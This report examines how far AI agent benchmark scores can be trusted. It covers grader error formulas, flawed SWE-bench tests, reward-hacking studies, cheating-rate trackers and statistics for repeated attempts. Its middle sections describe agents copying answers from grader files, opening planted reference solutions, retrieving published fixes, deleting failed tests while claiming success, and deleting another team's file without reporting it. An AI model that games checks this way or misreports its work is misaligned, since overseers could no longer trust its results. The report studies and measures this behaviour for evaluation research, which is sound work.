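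In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The correct final database is then the same as the original, so an agent that returns only empty replies can pass. In Zhu and colleagues' test, this agent outscored one based on GPT-4o, which had scored about 35%. Doing nothing is much less successful in the retail tasks, where 6% of the requests are impossible.

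Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%, though not every agent's score is 38 points too high. An agent that looks up the ticket, finds the rule and refuses the request should pass, but the grader also passes an agent that crashed before reading the request.

About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible by design, and the agent is supposed to say so. Requiring an explicit refusal on such tasks would help prevent an agent that stays silent from passing them, but an agent that calls every task impossible would still pass them all. Running both of these trivial agents on a benchmark shows how many points an agent can score without attempting the tasks.

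Maintainers have since repaired many of the faults. Zhu and colleagues helped correct CVE-Bench, and OSWorld-Verified addresses many of the problems with changing websites. Sierra's 2026 release includes more than 75 task fixes, according to EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, a guide to running the benchmark. Sierra lists corrected answer keys, clarified tasks and stricter grading criteria, but doesn't mention a specific fix for agents that do nothing.

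### How grader errors change a score

A simple formula shows how much a faulty grader can distort a score. Let p be the share of attempts that complete the task, s the share of completed attempts that the grader passes, and f the share of uncompleted attempts that it passes by mistake. Passes come from both groups, so

observed pass rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose an agent completes its task in 40 of 100 attempts. If the grader passes 95% of the completed attempts and 10% of the other 60, it gives 38 deserved passes and 6 undeserved ones.

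| Uncompleted attempts passed (f) | Deserved passes | Mistaken passes | Observed score | Share of passes that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38 | 0 | 38% | 100% |
| 10% | 38 | 6 | 44% | 86% |
| 25% | 38 | 15 | 53% | 72% |

Raising f from 10% to 25% increases the score by 9 points, even though the agent doesn't complete any additional tasks. An agent that never completes a task has p = 0, so its score equals f.

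If s and f stay the same, the score changes by s − f times the real improvement. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.25, when an agent goes from completing 40% of tasks to completing 50%, its score rises by only 7 points, from 53% to 60%. The same difference, J = s − f, determines whether random grader errors merely slow training.

If the grader's error rates are the same for two agents, the errors shrink the gap between their scores but don't reverse their order, as long as the pass rate for completed work (s) is higher than the pass rate for incomplete work (f). The order can reverse when the error rates differ between agents. Suppose the grader passes 95% of both agents' completed work. The first agent completes 40% of its attempts and the grader passes 25% of the rest, so it scores 53%. The second completes 45%, but the grader passes only 10% of the rest, so it scores 48%. This is a particular concern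 when comparing an agent before and after training, because training can teach it to produce incomplete work that the grader accepts.

If a developer knows s and f, the formula can be solved for the true completion rate:

p = (observed pass rate − f) / (s − f)

Estimating them requires people to check failed attempts as well as passed ones. Most audits have concentrated on one or the other.

### Tests that reject correct code

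SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, chosen in 2024 after three software engineers had reviewed each candidate. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, up only 6 percentage points in six months. To find out why it had risen so little, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems:

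- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation, as in the pyreverse task.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

Tests can check features that the task description doesn't mention. In one example from sympy, a mathematics library, the original developers fixed three bugs in one function at the same time. The benchmark's description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three, so an agent that does exactly what the description says can fail.

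The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Even if the 362 problems outside the audit have no flaws, that is more than the 5% to 10% Epoch AI had estimated for the whole benchmark. The audit was also much more likely to find tests that are too strict than too lenient, because a lenient test would help o3 pass and keep the problem out of the sample.

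If the flawed problems were all impossible, no model could score above about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI thinks its training data included information about some of the fixes. In one of these problems, which involves Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter in a later version.

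OpenAI looked for more evidence by having GPT-5 question three models about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some of the original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact code change when given only a problem's identifier and asked for its text and solution. This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points having seen them added to their scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 of them, while a separate review by five engineers per task confirmed 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

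The best models had already scored 80.3% on these tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so at least 10 points must have come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be deserved, since a model can guess what an unclear task requires. Others may come from tests that check too little, which the engineers gave as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share that the AI-assisted review found. Broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's overall score.

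### Would a maintainer accept the code?

In a 2025 study, METR asked whether code that passes the tests is good enough to use. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' own tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 submissions with the five-part rubric and found that none was ready to use.

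Only four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting errors, and one was missing part of the core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent per task on average. These are rough estimates by people who don't maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards.

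In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes written by five models, without being told who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years earlier.

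The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes, which shows how much their decisions can vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were still 24 points lower on average than the models' test scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points lower before the adjustment. About half of the changes that passed the tests wouldn't have been accepted.

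METR's adjustment is the grader formula with s = 0.68 and f = 0. It assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good code but never accept bad code. If they also accepted 10% of bad changes, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would correspond to a true rate of (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, instead of 50%. The real gap could then be larger than METR reports.

Other features of the study may have made the gap smaller or larger than it is in practice. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the models. But the models had only one try, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the old human fixes. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ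 for current models.

In the same study, maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests were too strict and had rejected a valid solution. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and it counted flawed tests even if they hadn't affected a particular solution. The sample is also so small that one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

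Whether rejected code counts as an uncompleted task depends on why it was rejected. Some of the changes in METR's study didn't solve the reported problem or broke other parts of the program, and the tests had wrongly passed them. Others worked but were too long or didn't follow the project's style. These would complete the task if a user had asked only for a working fix, but not if a maintainer had asked for code ready to merge.

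## How often do agents pass the check without doing the task?

Some of the code in METR's study passed its tests only because the tests missed a fault. An agent can also pass in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as by copying the published fix for a bug or changing the test that detects it. Researchers call this reward hacking. Reported rates of reward hacking range from zero to 100%, depending on the agent, the task, the instructions and what the researchers count as a hack.

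### Kinds of shortcut

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, sorts shortcuts into six types:

- Leaked answers: the agent takes the answer from information that isn't part of the problem, such as the grader's own files.
- Tampering: it changes the code or settings that produce the score.
- Skipped steps: it invents the output of work it was supposed to do.
- Weak checks: it submits something with the right format and little content.
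- Special-casing: it writes a solution that works only for the visible test cases.
- Disruption: it tries to make the grading fail in order to avoid a bad score.

Skipped steps made up 31% of the exploits in Thaman's tests, and leaked answers 24%.

An agent can take a shortcut and still produce the right result. In one attempt, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain records, but it copied a ready-made list from the grader's files instead. Thaman recorded the attempt as both correct and an exploit. The list would have satisfied someone who needed it once, but the attempt is no evidence that o3 can search a log. The US standards agency NIST (2025) argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the agent violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

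### Exposed and exploited tasks

A task with a shortcut isn't necessarily one where agents use it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, distinguish three stages. A task is exposed if the agent can reach information or controls that let it score without the intended ability. The agent exploits the task if it uses them to obtain or improve its score. The result is misleading if the score then overstates the agent's ability. The size of the distortion is

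G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

Suppose an agent can access the answers to 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. It copies 10 of them and gets credit for 9, but it could have solved 6 of those 9 without copying. The exposure rate is 20%, the exploitation rate is 10%, and the benchmark score is 3 points too high.

The largest counts of vulnerable tasks show how many tasks an agent can pass without doing them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, in which three frontier models were explicitly told to look for shortcuts. The models found shortcuts in 409 tasks (22%). *Terminal Wrench* (2026) also starts from 1,860 tasks and confirms 331 as hackable (18%). Both papers report 3,632 successful exploits, so they appear to describe the same attempts but count tasks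 by different rules. Neither percentage shows how often agents take shortcuts without being told to look for them.

Shao and colleagues looked for exploitation in 2,385 existing records from 15 benchmarks. They used a language model to judge each suspicious event and a program to check that the evidence the model cited existed. They found evidence of exposure and reward hacking in 67.0% of attempts at Frontier Science and in 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab, a set of research problems. In one AutoLab task, an agent had to design an efficient sorting procedure. It reproduced the best published one and got full marks, but its record contained no sign of an independent search.

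Those percentages cover two of the 15 benchmarks and aren't an average. Where Shao and colleagues had a comparison score, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. A value of 1.00 means the agent got full marks with the shortcut and none without it. These comparisons don't show how inflated a typical benchmark score is, because they come from cases where an exploit had already been found. Some of the researchers work at Tencent, which develops its own models.

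### Tests with a shortcut in reach

Researchers can measure exploitation directly by giving agents tasks with a known shortcut and logging whether they take it. Thaman, an independent researcher, wrote tasks in four areas, including data processing and speeding up programs. Agents had a command line, no internet access and 15 minutes per task. A grader that the agents couldn't access recomputed the right answer, and Thaman used fixed rules to search the logs for exploits. He followed what he considers common practice by leaving grading scripts and related files where an agent could read them, and didn't plant shortcuts on purpose.

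The 13 models took shortcuts at rates from 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The zeros are compatible with true rates of up to 1.3%. None of the models is newer than late 2025. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model, had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, while V3 learned mainly from demonstrations. This is consistent with reinforcement learning encouraging shortcuts, but all of the two models' training after the base model differed. Thaman finds the same pattern in models from three other developers. However, the Anthropic comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newer Sonnet 4.5, so general progress could explain the difference.

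Agents took shortcuts more often when the legitimate route was longer. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The median successful attempt without a shortcut grew from 12 tool calls to 23. The shortcut rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5.

Protecting the grader's files and checking each step more strictly cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed about the same (83.2% and 82.8%). The stable success rate is not very surprising, because the hidden recomputation had already failed agents that invented their results. The 6.5% is higher than the average of the 13 published rates, about 4.6%, so this comparison probably included harder or longer tasks.

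The fixed rules may miss exploits. Thaman checked 50 attempts that the rules had flagged and 50 that they hadn't. Three of the flagged attempts were false alarms, and none of the unflagged ones contained an exploit. But with a sample of 50, up to about 6% of unflagged attempts could still contain one. Unflagged attempts are over 90% of the total, so missing that many exploits would nearly double an average exploit rate of 6.5%.

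In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted a shortcut in each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1: a folder with the reference solution and the grader's tests. A program recorded whenever an agent opened those files. They ran five agents under five sets of instructions. The table shows the share of attempts in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
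|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the models, a general warning cut the rate by roughly half, and a more specific warning nearly eliminated the behavior. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer who knew the exact weakness would fix it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, opened the files more often after a general warning than without one. In one such attempt, it reasoned that using the reference solution was legitimate problem-solving.

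Roth and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the program detects only the planted shortcut. But the rates could also overstate exploitation in Shao and colleagues' sense, because an agent can open a file without using it to pass. The "no warning" column is especially hard to interpret because agents that read the files broke no explicit rule. Roth and colleagues describe a notice in the folder as indicating that agents shouldn't explore it, but the text they reproduce only explains what the files are for. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it.

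The ranking is also uncertain. Each percentage comes from about 88 attempts, so a rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The agents also used different harnesses.

### Rerunning a benchmark in isolation

Existing benchmarks may contain shortcuts that nobody planted. SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual use real bugs whose fixes are already public, so an agent may find the fix on the web or in the project's version history. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), the coding-tool company Cursor reports how scores changed under a stricter harness that hid the earlier history and blocked internet access except for software package downloads. The table shows how many points each model lost.

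| Model | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 14.1 (87.1% to 73.0%) | 9.1 (91.2% to 82.0%) |
| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 (74.7% to 54.0%) | 7.5 (79.2% to 71.6%) |

On Multilingual, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points, depending on how much reasoning they used.

A model reviewed all 731 of Opus 4.8 Max's attempts at SWE-bench Pro, without pass/fail results, and found that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. Those attempts account for about 55 percentage points of the 87.1% score, but isolating the agent lowered the score by only 14.1 points. If the isolated agent again solved every task it had first solved without retrieving the fix, it must also have solved about three-quarters of the tasks it had first solved after retrieving it. Retrieving a fix therefore doesn't show that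 the agent couldn't have found one by itself.

Isolation cut Opus 4.8 Max's lead over Opus 4.6 Max on Multilingual from 14.8 points to 6.0, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappeared. It also changed the Multilingual ranking, where Composer 2.5 fell from ninth of the 18 model settings in the usual setup to last in isolation.

The lost points reflect more than reward hacking, because blocking the web also removes documentation that a programmer might reasonably consult. Jain notes that the gaps depend on the prompt, and that agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor's copies of the tasks also predated a repair that removed the later history. Cursor has an interest in the result, since the article recommends the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, which is built from private code. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost the most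 on SWE-bench Pro, which makes it less likely that Cursor chose the method to favor its product.

Some developers block one of these routes before training begins. Song and colleagues disabled commands that reveal version history, to stop their coding agent from looking up known fixes. They kept network access because the agent needed it to install software, so the agent may still have been able to find fixes published on the web.

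The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four of its agent benchmarks were exposed to reward hacking through version history or web search. The developers removed the history leak before testing their two coding models. A model and human reviewers then found no significant reward hacking in the runs. This suggests that web access didn't lead to much cheating, but it doesn't show whether the models would have used the history. The developers were also judging their own models.

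### Reviewing the record of an attempt

Reviewing records of past runs requires no new runs and can reveal shortcuts that nobody anticipated. It works best when the shortcut is obvious. *EvilGenie* (2025), which tests agents on programming problems, reports that a model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Shortcuts are harder to find in long records. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes HackBench, a test built from records of 169 attempts at machine learning research tasks. In 41, the agent took a shortcut on its own. In the other 128, the team at Meta had a model insert one into a real record and adjust the later output to match. The shortcuts included leaving bad results out of an average and replacing a required model with an easier one. The median record has more than a million characters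 and 264 commands, only one of which belongs to the shortcut.

Eight models had to identify those commands. The F1 score again combines precision (the share of identified commands that were correct) with completeness, here called recall.

| Reviewer | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Muse Wonder | 61.5 | 65.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0 | 68.6% | 54.8% |
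| GLM-5.2 | 32.3 | 33.0% | 37.4% |

The other four models had F1 scores between 39 and 53. F1 also falls when a reviewer marks harmless commands, so Claude Opus 5's best score of 64.88 doesn't mean that it missed 35% of the cheating. If a shortcut takes one command, and a reviewer marks that command and a harmless one next to it, the reviewer's precision is 50%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 67. A person could still check that reviewer's report quickly.

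HackBench also doesn't measure how often a reviewer would wrongly accuse an agent of taking a shortcut, because every attempt in it contains one. If shortcuts are rare, false alarms could outnumber real cases. Suppose 2 of 100 attempts contain a shortcut, and a reviewer catches both but also flags 5% of the rest. That makes about seven flags, five of them false alarms.

Most of the shortcuts are also artificial. GPT-5.6 Sol first found the 41 natural cases when it screened the records, so the test omits any it missed, which may favor that model. Meta develops two of the eight models, including Muse Wonder, but they finished second and seventh.

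An agent's account of its own behavior reveals an exploit only some of the time. Of the exploits Thaman found in models with visible reasoning, 72% included an explicit rationale for the shortcut, often that it would save time. Asking the agent afterwards may not help either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. That result doesn't show how often each model cheated.

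### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat. Gray Swan averages the rate over 25 scenarios and keeps the tasks private so that they don't enter training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times.

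Gray Swan's page lists rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate.

Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tricks a grader, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary along the way. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

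Agents that behave very differently can have the same average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others has a rate of 4%, and so does an agent that cheats 4% of the time in all of them. The first has a specific weakness that a developer might be able to fix, while the second could cheat in any scenario.

Gray Swan tests other companies' models, which is an advantage over developers' reports on their own. But it works in AI safety and security, so it benefits from attention to risks in those areas. In its change log, it also credits Meta in connection with the reward-hacking benchmark, and Meta competes with the developers Gray Swan tests.

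None of these rates is an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary use. That depends on how common each kind of task is:

rate in use = sum over kinds of task of (share of all tasks × cheating rate on that kind)

An agent that takes a shortcut in 30% of the tasks that allow one will do so in 1.5% of all its tasks if 5% of them allow a shortcut, and in 15% if half of them do. Gray Swan measured cheating rates in scenarios its researchers chose, but not how common such scenarios are in real work.

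The cheating rate also depends heavily on the kind of shortcut. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other tests of reward hacking. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and only a hack can pass, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in the planted-folder test and least often on ImpossibleBench, so one test can't establish that one model is generally more prone to cheating than another.

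### Overstated success in real coding sessions

Studying real sessions avoids the problem of choosing scenarios, but these sessions usually have no grader, so the user has to rely on what the agent reports. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for false or misleading reports in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from the AI research organization Transluce, where Zhang works. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

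A language model applied a written rubric to each session. It labeled a case severe if the behavior was blatant and persistent, or if it had serious consequences, such as a destructive change that is hard to reverse.

| Severe behavior | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Weakening oversight or review without permission | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

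Zhang summarizes the rate as around 2% for each behavior, but that figure describes only the SWE-chat sessions. Severe overstatement occurred in about 1.1% of sessions across both collections, but this isn't a general rate either, because it depends on how many sessions each collection contributed. The large difference between the collections suggests that the users, tasks or models matter a great deal. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

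These figures aren't directly comparable with rates of reward hacking, because an agent may overstate its success without having tried to cheat on a test, and one that copies a published fix may describe its work accurately. The rubric was also designed to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so it may miss some. Transluce sells Docent, a tool for analyzing agents' records, so it has an interest in showing that such analysis is useful.

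Collections of complaints provide examples of reward hacking but don't show how often it happens. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, and a language model labeled 217 of them (6.0%) as reward hacking. Nobody has verified these reports. The site also doesn't count sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the 6.0% is a share of complaints, not of all sessions.

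## How many attempts does a reliable comparison need?

An agent can complete a task in one attempt and fail it in the next, even if the grader is perfect and the agent never cheats. A score based on one attempt per task therefore depends partly on luck. More attempts per task reduce the effect of luck, but they can't make up for a small set of tasks or correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time.

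### Why the same agent gets different scores

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when nothing about the agent changes. They tested three models in two harnesses on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, with two sampling settings for each combination. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in one configuration.

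Greedy decoding didn't remove this variation. In theory it always produces the same output, but tiny rounding differences on the server can change which token is most probable. In two greedy attempts at one Django task, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. In one attempt it then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

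Results also vary because of the agent's surroundings. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow web services, rate limits, retry rules and loose answer matching among the causes. Bao and colleagues couldn't make their simulated customer repeat the same random choices from one test to the next. Even software tests can give different results on the same code. Golubev and colleagues ran the tests for their training tasks 50 times and dropped tasks whose results changed. The results changed mostly because the tests called outside services or were sensitive to rounding.

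An agent's average score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual cases vary a lot. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1 on 32 test cases. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.9 on a scale of 100, but the agent passed just 15 cases in every run, failed one in every run, and had mixed results on the other 16. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

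### Two ways to score repeated attempts

The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The formulas consider every possible set of k attempts among the n. The first gives the share of sets with at least one success, and the second gives the share with no failures. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

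Suppose 8 of 10 attempts at a task succeed. The estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because any four attempts must include a success when only two failed. Raising the observed 80% to the fourth power would give 41% for pass^4, but this shortcut can count the same attempt more than once. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

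pass@k is useful when someone can recognize a successful attempt and discard the rest. Together AI reports that its coding agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt, averaged over 16 runs, and that pass@16 was 71.0%. When its software had to pick one of the 16 attempts without seeing the official test results, it solved only 59%. The remaining 12 points are successes that the agent produced but the software didn't pick.

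pass^k suits an agent that has to get the same kind of request right every time, such as one that handles refunds. It can't be calculated from the average success rate alone, because it depends on how success varies between tasks:

| Agent | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks and 60% of the time on the rest | 80% | 98.7% | 56% |
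| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the first row, pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. In the second, it is the average of 1 and 0.6⁴, or 0.56.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave each model 20 attempts at 507 business tasks, such as changing bookings and updating insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%, but Claude Opus 5 succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of tasks and Kimi-K3 on only 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

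The two measures can also show what training changed. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.8-27B's average success on these tasks from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found no clear change in pass@5 or pass@20, but their estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose. The trained agent had mainly become more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

Consistency is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds three others: whether the agent copes with changed conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how serious its failures are. An agent that sometimes gives up and one that sometimes deletes a customer's records can have the same pass^k.

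### The error in an average score

Suppose an agent solves 42% of 500 tasks, with one attempt at each. The standard error is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 500) = 0.022

or about 2.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 46%.

Some of this error comes from luck in the attempts, and the rest comes from the choice of tasks, since another 500 tasks of the same kind might be easier or harder. With M tasks and n attempts at each,

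variance of the score = (variance between tasks) / M + (variance between attempts) / (M × n)

Extra attempts shrink only the second term, so how much they help depends on how the variance divides between the two. For Together AI's agent, Bjarnason and colleagues measured an average score of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. That implies a roughly even split, because the total variance is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226 and the variance between attempts is about 500 × 0.015² = 0.113. The table uses an even split for the agent that scores 42%.

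| Attempts per task | Error for these 500 tasks only | Error for tasks of this kind | Error if every attempt counted as a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

The last column reflects the common mistake of treating each attempt as a separate task. Attempts at one task share its difficulty, so they are not independent evidence about how the agent would do on other tasks. If a task is beyond the agent's ability, we learn little more from sixteen failures than from the first few. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 points when they grouped attempts by task, and 2.5 points when they treated all 400 attempts as separate tasks.

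Li and colleagues avoided this mistake by resampling whole tasks together with all their attempts. Their standard error for Claude Opus 5 is 1.9 points. A single attempt per task would have given about 2.1, so the other 19 attempts made the average only slightly more precise. The extra attempts helped more for Kimi-K3, which was less consistent. Its standard error fell from about 2.2 points to 1.6.

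Readers also need to check which error a paper reports. Golubev and colleagues report that their agent scored 39.0% over ten runs, with a standard error of 0.5 points. That error measures the uncertainty in the agent's success rate on the 500 problems tested. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points for its success rate on similar problems in general.

A developer who can run only a fixed number of attempts gets a smaller standard error by spreading them over more tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 4 attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of 10 tasks, if the variance between tasks is five times the variance between attempts. Once the developer has used every task, only more attempts can reduce the error. Epoch AI's scores on the DeepSWE benchmark are based on four attempts at each of its 113 tasks. This gives a standard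 error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for one attempt per task, if the success rate is 50% and the variance splits evenly between tasks and attempts.

Mustahsan and colleagues also propose reporting the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a set of research questions. On the hardest level, the share was 30% for GPT-4o and 63% for GPT-5. They advise developers who are choosing an agent's components to trust an accuracy gain only if this share rises too. That rule is too strict, because the share also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task would have a share of zero.

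### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose the agent that solved 210 of 500 tasks has a new version that solves 230, a gain of 4 points. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, and the gain could easily be luck. But both versions attempted the same tasks. If the new version solved 50 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 30 that the old one solved, the error is

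√(50 + 30 − (50 − 30)² / 500) / 500 = 0.018

or 1.8 points. The gain is now more than twice its standard error. Comparing task by task removes most of the effect of task difficulty, because a hard task tends to lower both scores.

Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models this way in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. As a rule of thumb, the error of a task-by-task difference is about as large as the error of one model's score, which would be 2.2 points here. The error of the difference can be smaller for closely related agents.

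Repeated attempts help more when comparing two models problem by problem than when measuring a single score. The comparison cancels out the difficulty of the problems, which both models share, and most of the remaining error often comes from chance variation between attempts. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for a significant result if we treat their scores as unrelated. Comparing problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

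Wang also used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one attempt per task, the difference between the runs was 1.7 times its standard error. Averaging each run's results over five successive checkpoints increased this ratio to 3.5.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many full runs of SWE-bench Verified each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The table uses their median standard deviation of 1.5 points and the usual 5% significance level.

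| Real improvement | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

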